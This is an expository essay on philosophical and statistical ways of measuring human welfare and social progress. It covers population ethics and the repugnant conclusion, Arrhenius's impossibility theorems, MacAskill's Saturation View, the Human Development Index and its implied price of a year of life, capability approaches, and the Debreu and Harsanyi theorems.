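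Medical Xpress (2019) reports that Kevin Lang recommends measuring suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage instead of relying on happiness surveys. These are valuable checks, but none shows whether a healthy person is miserable, so it makes sense to use them alongside surveys.

A survey score fails as a final criterion because it has a maximum. Once everybody answers 10, the average can't rise, even if people later cure dementia or discover new pleasures. A world of people contented enough to answer 10 would also score the same as a world of people ten times happier. Researchers could add an 11, but people would still rate their lives against the best they think possible. Suppose a woman's life rates 90 on a fixed scale and the best life she can imagine rates 120, so she answers 7.5. If her life fell to 60 and she could no longer imagine anything better, she would answer 10.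 A government could therefore raise scores by limiting what people can imagine, for example by banning foreign films and closing the universities.

Hedonists don't have to accept any of this, because they can say that the criterion is how people feel and that surveys are only evidence of it. This position is better, but it gives up the main advantage of using reported happiness, which is that researchers have measured it.

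The surveys also leave people out. Gallup doesn't survey anyone under 15, and it can't survey people with severe dementia, many people with profound intellectual disabilities, or people not yet born. Relatives and carers can sometimes judge how a person is feeling, but they can't say where on the ladder that person would stand. A cure for a painful disease of infancy would hardly affect the average until the children were old enough to answer, except through their parents' relief.

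## Adding up lives of different number and quality

Suppose researchers solved these problems and could measure everyone's lifetime welfare exactly, including that of infants and people with dementia, on a scale where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. We would still need a population axiology, which is a rule for ranking populations that may differ in size, in membership and in how well people live. For n people with welfare levels w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, the three simplest rules are:

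- *Total:* value = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
- *Average:* value = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) ÷ n
- *Critical level:* value = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c), where c is a fixed level above zero that a new life must exceed before it makes the world better

The three rules always agree when comparing populations of the same size but can disagree sharply when the sizes differ. Over a few centuries, almost any large decision changes how many people will live.

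### The total rule

Ten billion people at a welfare level of 100 have a total welfare of 1 trillion. Twenty trillion people at 0.1 have a total of 2 trillion, so the second population is better by the total rule. More generally, the rule implies that for any large population of people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Derek Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. Arrhenius notes in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that Henry Sidgwick had already seen this implication in 1874. Parfit pictured the larger population eating potatoes and listening to Muzak, a bland background music, but their lives might instead contain great joys that only just outweigh great pains.

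Under the total rule, a large enough number of lives can also outweigh terrible suffering. If we add a billion people at −100 to the twenty trillion, the total falls only to 1.9 trillion, which still exceeds the total for the ten billion excellent lives. Philosophers call this the *very* repugnant conclusion.

It is hard to reject the repugnant conclusion just by refusing to trade quality of life for numbers of people. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, points out that nearly everyone would agree that our world of about eight billion people is better than a world containing one person who is slightly happier than our average. So some trades of quality for numbers must be acceptable. Suppose doubling the population is always worth lowering everybody's welfare by 1. Then 20 billion people with welfare of 99 are better than 10 billion at 100, 40 billion at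 98 are better still, and after 99 steps an enormous number of people are at 1. If each population is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. Anyone who disagrees has to find a step where doubling the population stops being worth a loss of 1, and no step looks very different from its neighbours.

Arrhenius discusses an answer Parfit gave late in his life, which was to deny that each larger population in the chain is better than the one before. Parfit thought the two are only "imprecisely" equally good, and small differences can add up along the chain, so the first population can still be better than the last. He assumed that the best things in life, such as art and deep friendship, disappear along the way. Arrhenius thinks this answer might work where they do disappear, but people in the last population could have just as many of the best things as people in the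 first and suffer much more.

### The average and critical-level rules

The average rule avoids the repugnant conclusion, since an average of 0.1 is far below an average of 100. A critical level of 5 also avoids it, because each life at 0.1 then counts as −4.9. The twenty trillion people at 0.1 score −98 trillion, while the ten billion people at 100 score 950 billion. But both rules give wrong results when we add people to an existing population.

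| Population | Total | Average | Critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 950 |
| The ten, plus one person at −100 | 900 | 81.8 | 845 |
| The ten, plus a hundred people at 50 | 6,000 | 54.5 | 5,450 |
| The ten, plus a hundred people at 1 | 1,100 | 10 | 550 |

Under the average rule, adding one person whose life is torture is better than adding a hundred people whose lives are very good when the hundred would lower the average more. Arrhenius (2000) named this kind of result the *sadistic conclusion* in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. The average rule also counts creating miserable people as an improvement when everyone else is even more miserable. If ten people are at −100, adding ten more at −90 raises the average to −95.

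The critical-level rule handles the hundred people at 50 well but fails with the hundred people at 1. Each of them counts as 1 − 5 = −4, so adding them changes the score by −400, while adding the tortured person changes it by only −105. The rule therefore treats creating a hundred lives that are good for the people who live them as worse than creating one life of torture. A defender could reasonably say that lives at 1 are too poor to be worth creating, but that doesn't explain why creating enough of them is worse than creating a life of torture.

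Lowering the critical level reduces this problem but moves the theory closer to the repugnant conclusion. Even with a critical level of 5, twenty trillion people at 5.1 score 2 trillion and beat the ten billion at 100. Whether that is repugnant depends on how good a life at 5.1 is.

The exact critical level can decide which future counts as better. Of the two histories compared at the start, one has ten billion people alive at a time for 1,000 years at a yearly welfare of 8, and the other has one billion for 100,000 years at 6. If we apply a critical level to each year of life, the longer history is better at a level of 5 (100 trillion against 30 trillion) but worse at 5.9 (10 trillion against 21 trillion), and nobody has a good way to choose between those levels.

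We could also combine the total and the average, for instance by adding 8 billion times the average to the total. This gives the two equal weight in a world of 8 billion people. But in a population of twenty trillion, the average contributes only 1/2,500 as much as the total, and the twenty trillion people at 0.1 again score higher than the ten billion at 100.

### Arrhenius's theorem

A cleverer formula might seem to be the answer, but the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no formula can satisfy everything we would want from it. His 2000 paper shows that any ranking based on welfare that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive consequences. He has proved several similar theorems since, and *Reconstructing Arrhenius* sets out the conditions behind six of them. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*,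 picks out a particularly simple one with four conditions, which all assume that other things are equal:

- *Quality.* There is at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members all have very low positive welfare.
- *Inequality aversion.* Take any group of well-off people and any two lower levels of welfare. If a large enough group lives at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to live at the middle level.
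- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
- *Dominance addition.* Making everyone who exists better off, and adding people whose lives are good, does not make a population worse.

Each condition seems hard to deny, but they cannot all be true. Suppose that population A, with ten billion people at welfare level 100, satisfies the quality condition, and that anything from 0 to 1 counts as very low positive welfare.

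1. Raise everyone in A to 101 and add 19.99 trillion people at 0.1. By dominance addition, the new population is at least as good as A.
2. Put all twenty trillion people at 0.2 instead. Average welfare rises from about 0.15 to 0.2 and nobody is better off than anyone else. By inequality aversion, this is at least as good as the population in step 1. (If the added group were too small for this, a larger one would do.)
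3. Raise everyone from 0.2 to 0.3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better than the population in step 2.
4. Everyone in step 3 still has very low positive welfare, so by the quality condition A is at least as good.

If "better than" is transitive, these comparisons together imply that A is both at least as good as and worse than the same population. That is a contradiction, so at least one condition must be false.

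Each rule already discussed breaks one of the conditions. The total rule breaks the quality condition, since twenty trillion people at 0.3 have six times A's total. The average rule and the critical-level rule break dominance addition, because the 19.99 trillion people at 0.1 lower the score even though everyone in A has gained.

Inequality aversion looks the weakest of the four in this example. In step 2, ten billion people lose nearly everything so that everybody else can gain 0.1, and someone might reasonably call that the repugnant step. But *Reconstructing Arrhenius* lists inequality aversion as a consequence of non-elitism, which says roughly that gains to enough worse-off people can make up for a slight loss to one well-off person. Anyone who rejects inequality aversion therefore has to reject non-elitism too.

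Doubts about how precisely welfare can be measured do not help much. Some conditions in this field compare average welfare, which makes sense only if we can say how large people's gains and losses are. The four conditions here need only a ranking of welfare levels, and the numbers in the example just make it easier to follow. Arrhenius, in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, likewise presents a theorem that needs much less precise measurement, partly because another theorist had hoped to escape Parfit's paradox by denying that such precision is possible.

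### Leaving some comparisons open

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, thinks these theorems count against *total orderings*, rankings that put every pair of outcomes in order. Any total ordering has to break one of the conditions outright. He argues that AI systems and rule-bound bureaucracies should instead use rankings that leave some comparisons open when they make high-stakes decisions about people's lives.

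He proves that leaving open a single condition is not enough. Suppose we are unsure only about the quality condition, so we don't rank A against the twenty trillion people at 0.3. The other three conditions still imply that the twenty trillion are better than A, which settles the comparison and makes the quality condition false. The same happens with any other single condition, so at least two must be uncertain. If we leave open both quality and dominance addition, the contradiction disappears, and A is unranked against all three enormous populations.

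Eckersley also considers someone who thinks one total ordering is correct but doesn't know which. Every total ordering breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities that each condition fails must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle with n steps, at least one condition must have a probability of failing of 1/n or more.

These are lower limits on uncertainty for someone who does not want to reject any of the conditions outright. They don't rule out a correct total ordering. Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion can give up the quality condition, keep the total rule, and rank everything without contradiction. Eckersley replies that people disagree so much about these conditions that it would be irresponsible to build a choice among them into a powerful system now. That is good advice for designers, but it depends on how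 much people currently know and agree, not on the proof.

Leaving a comparison open also doesn't fully satisfy the quality condition, which requires A to be at least as good as the larger population. If the two are unranked, A isn't at least as good, though the person no longer has to call it worse.

Eckersley says the biggest difficulty is deciding how to act when the ranking doesn't determine which option is better. He suggests doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option, treating the options as equally good, or doing more research, and admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is also a choice, and sometimes a terrible one. Using probabilities makes it easier to act, since a system can choose the option most likely to be best and ask for supervision when the margin is small. But someone first has to supply the probabilities, and the theorem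 shows only that they can't all be below a certain size.

### Identical best lives

All of these rules use only people's welfare levels. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft published by a research organisation in April, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this is where they go wrong. He developed the proposal with Christian Tarsney. It starts from two principles that nearly every population axiology accepts:

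- *Pareto:* if two worlds contain the same people, nobody is worse off in one of them, and somebody is better off there, then that world is better.
- *Anonymity:* if two worlds have the same number of people at each welfare level, they are equally good, whoever the people are.

Suppose a world contains a poet with welfare of 98, an explorer with 99 and a biologist with 100. Pareto implies that the world would be better if all three had 100. Anonymity implies that this better world is as good as one with three copies of the biologist, each with 100. So three copies of the biologist are better than the original three people. The same argument applies to trillions of people, and MacAskill thinks it could one day matter in practice, because a civilisation that could run minds on computers could copy the most efficient one endlessly. The energy example in the discussion of hedonism had a similar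 result, but this argument works for any theory of welfare on which identical lives can be the best ones.

MacAskill finds a world of identical lives impoverished. He asks us to imagine a wonderful moment that nobody experiences because the same resources could let people relive another moment that is very slightly better. He also thinks that most people, if they could live extremely long lives, would choose many different wonderful experiences over repeating the best one, even if they could never get bored. If variety matters within a life, it may also matter across lives.

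### How the Saturation View rewards variety

MacAskill imagines all possible types of experience as a landscape, with similar types close together. A good experience adds its welfare to its own place and to nearby places. The value at each place increases with the welfare built up there, but each extra unit of welfare adds less value than the one before (the function is *concave*), and the value never goes above a ceiling (it is *bounded*). Bad experiences build up separately in the same way. The value of a world is the sum of the good across the landscape minus the sum of the bad.

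MacAskill's toy example is a three-by-three grid in which each cell is a type of experience. The central cell holds experiences that are barely good or barely bad (welfare between −0.01 and 0.01). Any other experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. A cell with welfare x has a value of x ÷ (x + 1), so welfare of 1 gives 0.5, 3 gives 0.75, and no amount gives more than 1.

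Suppose we have 24 units of welfare to distribute.

- *Copies:* All 24 units go to one type in the middle of a side. This covers six cells with 4 units each, for a value of 6 × 4 ÷ 5 = 4.8.
- *Variety:* Each of the eight outer types gets 3 units. After spreading, each corner cell has 1.75 units, each side cell has 3, and the centre has 5. The value is 4 × 0.636 + 4 × 0.75 + 0.833 = 6.4.

Copies can never exceed 6, because even an infinite number of them affect only six cells, while a varied world can get arbitrarily close to 9. Copying is therefore worse here even if the copies have a million times as much welfare.

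The toy example also avoids the repugnant conclusion. Barely good experiences affect only the central cell, so a world that contains nothing else is worth less than 1, however many there are. Inequality aversion is the condition that fails in the circle that proves Arrhenius's theorem. If we start with a rich and varied population, making everyone better off and adding any number of barely good experiences improves the world. But then replacing everything with equal, barely good experiences would lose the variety. MacAskill keeps a weaker version of the egalitarian condition, which applies only when the types of experience stay the same.

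This depends on an assumption that he calls *low-welfare confinement*, that barely good experiences can fill only a limited part of the landscape. He argues that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, have no barely good versions, though others, such as riding a bicycle, do. He also argues that the landscape only represents our judgements about value, and most of us judge that no amount of barely good experiences, such as eating potatoes and listening to Muzak, would cover all that is worth having. But this second defence means that the view can't also be independent evidence against the repugnant conclusion, because we drew the landscape partly by rejecting that conclusion.

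Another advantage of a bounded scale is that it limits how much an unlikely outcome can add to the expected value. Under the total rule, a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough population can be worth more than a guaranteed utopia. In the toy example, a one-in-a-billion chance can add at most 9 billionths.

### Very bad worlds

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view concerns suffering. If there is also a limit to how bad each kind of suffering can make the world, then adding more of a kind that is already widespread makes the world hardly any worse. Suppose six cells of the grid each contain a million units of suffering and there are no good experiences anywhere. Doubling the suffering lowers the value of the world by about 0.000003, while adding a single barely good experience worth 0.005 raises it by about 0.005, so doing both counts as an improvement. He calls this the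 "cheap suffering" problem.

If suffering added up without limit while good experiences had a ceiling, no future, however good, would be worth even the tiniest risk of enough suffering. Enough barely bad experiences would also outweigh any amount of bliss, which is a negative version of the repugnant conclusion. MacAskill therefore leans towards a ceiling for suffering too, set extremely high so that it causes a problem only when there are astronomical numbers of near-identical victims.

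He also argues that any theory which limits how bad a world can be, and tells people to maximise expected value, faces the same difficulty. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering. One option would create a single barely good life if the universe is empty, and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. Under any such theory, you should take this option if the full universe is already bad enough. The problem therefore isn't peculiar to the Saturation View, but that makes it no easier to accept. A theory counts people wrongly if it implies that adding a trillion tortured people is nearly as good as leaving them out.

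### Objections to valuing variety

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the world of copies is better than the varied one, because moving from copies to variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's better. Following Nick Bostrom, he says we should ask how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at. MacAskill replies in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that this would also rule out any value in art or the natural environment beyond what they do for people. It would, but people who think only welfare matters will gladly accept that. MacAskill also replies that a person who chooses a varied life gives up some of the best possible moments, and no one thinks those moments have a complaint. Thornley can answer that this person gets to enjoy the variety, while nobody lives through all the lives in a varied world.

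Readers of the draft on Forethought's newsletter raised several further objections:

- *Copies would have false relationships.* If everyone is a copy of one person from the varied world, the friends they seem to have don't exist. On most theories except hedonism this makes their lives worse, so the varied world might be better simply because its inhabitants are better off. Another reader adds that copying an entire improved Earth, with real friendships between different people, seems much less objectionable.
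- *A new pleasure could outweigh endless bliss.* Once a kind of bliss has reached its ceiling, giving it to any number of additional people is worth less than letting one person eat the world's first M&M.
- *Some barely good lives are varied.* A life of great joys and great pains that almost cancel out can include every kind of good experience, so enough of these lives would still be better than a billion marvellous ones.
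- *The ceiling needs a reason.* A logarithm also gives less value to each extra copy, but it never stops rising. If we used one, a large enough number of barely good lives would win again.
- *Distant lives would matter.* How good it is to help someone here would depend on whether people in other galaxies had already had similar experiences. In an infinite universe every kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times, and then nothing anyone does would make a difference.

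MacAskill's best answer to the M&M case is that each identical life is worth only very slightly less than the one before. The loss becomes noticeable only after, say, trillions of trillions of copies, so in ordinary circumstances the view agrees with the total rule. This also helps with distant galaxies, unless the universe is infinite. For the infinite case, he leans towards using a kind of number that allows infinitely small increases, so a new happy life would still break a tie between two worlds. He accepts the result about lives of joys and pains, which he says doesn't seem repugnant to him. He makes individual experiences the unit partly because using whole lives would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with more ordinary ones.

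One reader worried that this view could favor inequality. If a billion people have similar, moderately good lives, giving all of an extra resource to one person could count as better than sharing it, because that person could then live in a way nobody else does. MacAskill agrees that this is possible, but only if the person's life becomes different in kind, not just happier.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the whole method. It argues that variety matters because people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways, as John Stuart Mill thought, and that a theorist can't draw the landscape before they have done so. The practical side of this objection is convincing, since the landscape exists only in the toy example, and so for now the Saturation View fails the first of the four questions. But Cosmos Institute grants that some futures are much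 better than others, and anyone who believes this needs some view about what makes them better, even if they expect to revise it.

### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

The search for a rule that avoids the repugnant conclusion may have been a mistake. In a 2021 joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 other researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, argue that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They add that the conclusion gives no reason to doubt ethics as a whole, and that a theory's other features matter and may be decisive. They endorse neither the repugnant conclusion nor the total rule. MacAskill and Tarsney both signed, so they think an adequate theory may imply the conclusion, even though they are working on one that doesn't.

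The signatories had different reasons, and not all of them accept each other's. One is that people's intuitions about the case may be unreliable. We are bad at imagining trillions of people and at seeing how small amounts add up. We may also picture ourselves in one of the populations and prefer the one where we would be better off. And we may think of a life barely worth living as a bad life, when by definition it is slightly good. Parfit (2016) replies to the point about large numbers that people who can't picture a trillion lives can still understand, and do believe, the claim that *no* number of barely good lives would be better than many very good ones. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't address the suspicion that people are imagining lives that are worse than barely good.

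Another reason is that rules which seem to avoid the repugnant conclusion have a very similar implication once other people already exist. Suppose a hundred people in the past lived at −10. If we add ten people at 100, the overall average is 0. If we add 20,000 people at 0.1 instead, it is about 0.05. So the average rule also favours a crowd of barely good lives over a few excellent ones here. If every serious rule has implications like this, they can't be a reason to reject the total rule in particular. Some of the signatories even treat the impossibility theorems as arguments for the repugnant conclusion, because the quality condition may be the easiest to give up.

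Some signatories point out that the enormous population may never be possible, and that the competing theories might agree about every choice people will actually face. That gives a government good reason not to worry about the repugnant conclusion. It is less helpful for defining success, because the definition has to cover worlds that may never exist. However, people's reactions to a world this strange should be given less weight.

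Finally, some signatories doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning. This matters for ordinary choices too. Suppose one future has five billion people whose average life satisfaction is 7 out of 10, and another has ten billion at 5. If a life at a score of 2 is neither good nor bad, as some researchers assume, the total rule ranks the larger population higher, by 30 billion points to 25 billion. If the neutral score is 4, the smaller population ranks higher, by 15 billion to 10 billion.

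## Combining several goods into one measure

All the rules for adding up lives start from a single number for each person's welfare. If several things are good for people, as objective list theories hold, someone must first combine them into that number. Measures of humanity's success have a similar problem, since income, schooling and length of life each leave out what the others include. The natural solution is to average them in an index.

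### The Human Development Index

The best-known index of this kind is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in 1990. It turns three quantities into scores between 0 and 1 and then combines the scores. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the formula, which simplifies to:

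- Health = (life expectancy − 20) ÷ 65
- Education = the average of (years of schooling a child can expect ÷ 18) and (years of schooling the average adult has had ÷ 15)
- Income = ln(income per person ÷ $100) ÷ ln(750)
- HDI = (Health × Education × Income)^(1/3)

Because income enters as a logarithm, each doubling of income adds the same amount to the income score. Benin scores 0.628 for health (a life expectancy of 60.8 years), 0.396 for schooling and 0.550 for income ($3,806), which gives it an HDI of 0.515. The latest HDI values, for 2025, range from 0.410 in South Sudan to 0.975 in Iceland, according to Rediff's *India Breaks Into High Human Development League For First Time* (2026).

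Multiplying three scores and taking the cube root gives their *geometric* mean. Until 2010, UNDP used the ordinary *arithmetic* mean, which adds the scores and divides by three. The choice can reverse a ranking:

| | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Society B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

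With the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 on one score always makes up for a loss of 0.1 on another. With the geometric mean, equal percentage gains count equally, so raising an income score from 0.3 to 0.33 raises the combined score as much as raising a health score from 0.9 to 0.99. Both rules use the same data, and more data could not show which is right, because the choice depends on a judgment about how far good health can make up for poverty.

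The weights can also change the ranking. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) puts Brunei slightly ahead of Costa Rica, by 0.837 to 0.833. Costa Ricans live 5.5 years longer and their children can expect 2.6 more years of schooling, but income per person is more than three times as high in Brunei. If health counted for twice as much as education or income, Costa Rica would lead by about 0.86 to 0.84.

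National averages also don't show who has what. UNDP publishes a version of the index that lowers scores for inequality, which takes India from 0.700 to 0.490. Suppose, though, that two villages each have 100 people, of whom 50 are healthy and 50 have been to school. In the first village, the same 50 people have both advantages and the other 50 have neither. In the second, everybody has exactly one. Health and schooling each have the same average and the same inequality in both villages, so even the adjusted index gives them the same score. UNDP acknowledges this and explains that it would need all the data on each person from a single survey, which many countries don't have.

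Such an average is most likely to miss people who lack several basic things at once. Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low* (2026) reports that the world's HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, and that the number of people in "multidimensional poverty" has risen for the first time since UNDP began counting them in 2010.

### The price of a year of life

Any index that combines income with life expectancy puts a price on a year of life, whether or not its designers meant it to. The price is the additional income that would keep a country's score the same if its life expectancy fell by a year. For small changes, the current HDI formula implies:

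price of a year = income × ln(income ÷ 100) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

This comes to about $340 in Benin and $2,100 in Costa Rica.

Martin Ravallion, then head of research on development at the World Bank, worked out these prices when UNDP switched to the geometric mean. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011) puts a year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and at about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a year and shortened the average life by a year would therefore have raised the country's score. The richest country's price was more than 17,000 times Zimbabwe's, although its income was only 460 times as high. The switch had lowered the price of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. Schooling has the opposite problem. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2012)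 finds that the index values an extra year of schooling at many times its economic return.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, reports that Francisco Rodríguez, defending the index for UNDP, replied that money values for longer life are irrelevant to the HDI and that even calculating them is incorrect. The index was never meant to guide government spending. But Ravallion's argument is stronger, because any formula in which income can make up for shorter lives puts a price on longer life, whether or not anyone states it.

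A stronger defense is that one more year of life expectancy adds almost the same amount to Benin's score (0.0042) as to Costa Rica's (0.0046). The price of that year in dollars is six times higher in Costa Rica mainly because an additional dollar adds much less to the score there, which seems right. This explains much of the gap in price between rich and poor countries, but it doesn't justify the result for Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the formula's minimum that its income score was nearly zero. A few cents could raise that score by as large a percentage as a year of life raised the health score, and a geometric mean counts equal percentage gains equally.

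The economist Sudhir Anand would go back to the arithmetic mean. According to *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, he thinks an extra year of life should have the same value in a rich country as in a poor one. The arithmetic mean gives it the same value in index points. With the present minimum and maximum for life expectancy, an extra year would add 1 ÷ (3 × 65), or 0.0051, in every country. But the arithmetic mean also lets a rich country easily offset short lives with high income, which is why it was abandoned.

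Ravallion prefers a different family of indices. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that these give more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings of countries. It then builds an index without either fault by dropping the assumptions that cause them. The test in each case is whether the results look sensible, so people are using judgements about what matters to correct the formula.

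### Sen's open list and Nussbaum's thresholds

The HDI grew out of Amartya Sen's *capability approach*, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. A rich man who fasts and a poor man who starves may eat equally little, but the rich man could eat if he chose to. Income is only a means to such abilities, and people need different amounts of it. Someone who can't walk, for example, needs more money to get around as well as other people.

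Sen helped Haq design the Human Development Index, although he doubted at first that one number could represent anything so complicated. Haq persuaded him that only another single number could draw attention away from GDP. Sen still refuses to fix one list of capabilities, or one set of weights, for all purposes. In a 2004 article he argues that the right list depends on its purpose, and that a theorist who settles it in advance takes the decision away from public discussion.

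Some societies can be ranked without fixing the weights. Suppose we score societies A and B with a weighted arithmetic mean and split the weight not given to income equally between health and education. A scores higher whenever income's share is below about 42%. If everyone wants a share between 20% and 40%, they can agree that A is better without agreeing on the weights. If some of them want 50%, Sen would leave the two societies unranked. A society that scored 0.6 on everything would rank below B whatever the weights.

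This is a sensible way to run a debate, but Sen's own point about adaptation applies here too, because people may give little weight to things they have learned to do without. Sen answers that open discussion, including with people from other societies, can correct such blind spots. If so, the weights people choose can be mistaken, and it makes sense to ask what the right ones would be.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum does give a list. It has ten central capabilities:

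- living a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault
- using the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment
- practical reason, meaning the ability to plan one's own life
- living with and for other people, with self-respect
- living with concern for animals and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum argues that a decent society must bring every citizen above a threshold on each of ten capabilities. More of one can't make up for too little of another. If the threshold is 0.5 on each score, society B passes and society A fails, and A would still fail even with perfect scores for health and education. The list also protects people who are left out by measures of output and intelligence, because a disabled person's shortfall counts as much as anyone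 else's.

Thresholds are less useful when a society can't meet all of them. Suppose a government can bring either 1,000 people up to the threshold for health or 900 up to the threshold for education. Nussbaum says that in such cases every option wrongs somebody, which may well be true, but the government still has to choose. Thresholds also don't rank two societies that have both met them all, even if people in one live far better. Nussbaum doesn't need them to, because she offers her list as a minimum that justice requires, but a criterion of success has to compare societies above that minimum too.

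### The UN's 31 indicators

The United Nations has tried to measure progress without first deciding on weights. In 2025 its Secretary-General appointed economists and statisticians to a High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which was to propose measures to complement GDP. The group's report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), offers a dashboard of 31 indicators under four headings: current wellbeing, equity, sustainability, and basic principles such as peace. The indicators include healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness, deaths in conflict, and time spent on unpaid care, which GDP omits.

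The group concedes that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard can't show whether the country is better off overall. It therefore also recommends developing a few headline numbers, but its members could not agree on one. They call the HDI's equal weights "essentially arbitrary" and find problems with the alternatives. Statisticians can derive weights from patterns in the data, but this only hides the value judgements. Experts or the public can choose the weights, but the result depends on who takes part and how the question is worded. Researchers can also try to infer weights from people's preferences, for instance by estimating how much income and health each add to life satisfaction, but that would bring back the difficulties of interpreting survey answers.

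One option the group describes would adjust household income for inequality. A simple version could multiply average income by (1 − Gini) ÷ (1 − a reference Gini). The Gini index is 0 when everybody has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. With a reference of 0.35, a country with an average income of $20,000 and a Gini of 0.50 would score about $15,400, while one with $16,000 and a Gini of 0.30 would score about $17,200, so the more equal country would rank higher. The second option would reduce the figure further for poor health, pollution and other shortfalls, but researchers have not yet estimated most of the weights it needs.

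Governments haven't agreed on this either. UN (2026) records that some want no headline number, some want several, and some want a single index. They resumed talks in November, aiming to negotiate a General Assembly resolution.

### When a ranking has a score

These disagreements might mean only that nobody has found the right formula yet. A monist about value, who thinks there is ultimately one basic good, can argue that there must be a correct formula to find. The argument relies on a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1954. Suppose worlds differ in ways that we can describe with a list of numbers, such as amounts of knowledge and friendship. If a ranking of these worlds has three properties, we can give every world a score so that better worlds always have higher scores:

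- *Completeness:* of any two worlds, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity:* if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- *Continuity:* if one world is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change to either.

Suppose for simplicity that more of each good is always better. Take a world with 9 units of knowledge and 4 of friendship, and compare it with balanced worlds, which have equal amounts of both. It is better than the world with 4 of each and worse than the world with 9 of each. Completeness means we can compare it with every balanced world in between. Continuity rules out a sudden jump from worse to better as we go up, so one of these balanced worlds must be exactly as good as the original world. If that balanced world has 6 of each, the original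 world's score is 6. We can score every other world in the same way, and transitivity guarantees that the scores put them all in the right order.

Continuity fails if one good always takes priority over another. Mill seems to have ranked higher pleasures above lower ones in this way. Philosophers call a ranking like this *lexical*, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

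Suppose freedom takes priority over pleasure, and one world has 5 units of freedom and 10 of pleasure. Worlds with no pleasure and 5.1, 5.01 or 5.001 units of freedom are all better than this one. But the world they approach, with exactly 5 units of freedom and no pleasure, is worse. If both goods can vary smoothly, no scoring system can represent this ranking. At each level of freedom, a scoring system would need a gap between the scores for no pleasure and for some pleasure, and the gaps for different levels couldn't overlap. Each gap would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more levels of freedom than fractions.

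Giving up continuity doesn't help someone who thinks different goods can't be compared, because a lexical ranking still puts every pair of worlds in order. A ranking that puts freedom before pleasure needs two numbers for each world instead of one. One number is enough if the goods come in whole units and there is a limit to how much pleasure a world can contain. If the limit is 99 units, the score could be 100 × freedom + pleasure.

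Some philosophers have given up transitivity, partly because of results like Arrhenius's theorem. But without it, world A could be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, and then none of the three is best. This is awkward for a criterion of success, so most of the debate is about completeness.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Debreu's theorem gives an order but not a unit. If we squared all the scores in the last example, the better worlds would still score higher, so we can't conclude that a score of 6 is twice as good as 3. John Harsanyi obtained a more specific formula in 1955 by considering risk as well. He assumed that:

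1. Each person's preferences, including preferences between gambles, follow the standard axioms of expected utility theory. They are complete, transitive and continuous, and also satisfy *independence*, which says that if one option is better than another, a given chance of the first is better than the same chance of the second when everything else is equal.
2. The ranking of options for society follows the same axioms.
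3. If everybody is indifferent between two options, the options are equally good for society. (If everybody also prefers one, it is better.)

It follows that the value of an option for society is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

value = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

An example with two people shows why the formula has to be a sum. In one coin toss, the coin decides which person gets 10 units of utility and which gets 0. In a second toss, it decides whether both get 10 or both get 0. Either way, each person has an even chance of 10 or 0, so both are indifferent between the tosses. By the third assumption, the tosses are equally good for society. By the second, the two unequal outcomes must have the same average value as the two equal ones. If the value of 0 for both is 0 and the value of 10 for both is 20, the unequal outcomes must average 10, so the formula can't include a separate penalty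 for inequality.

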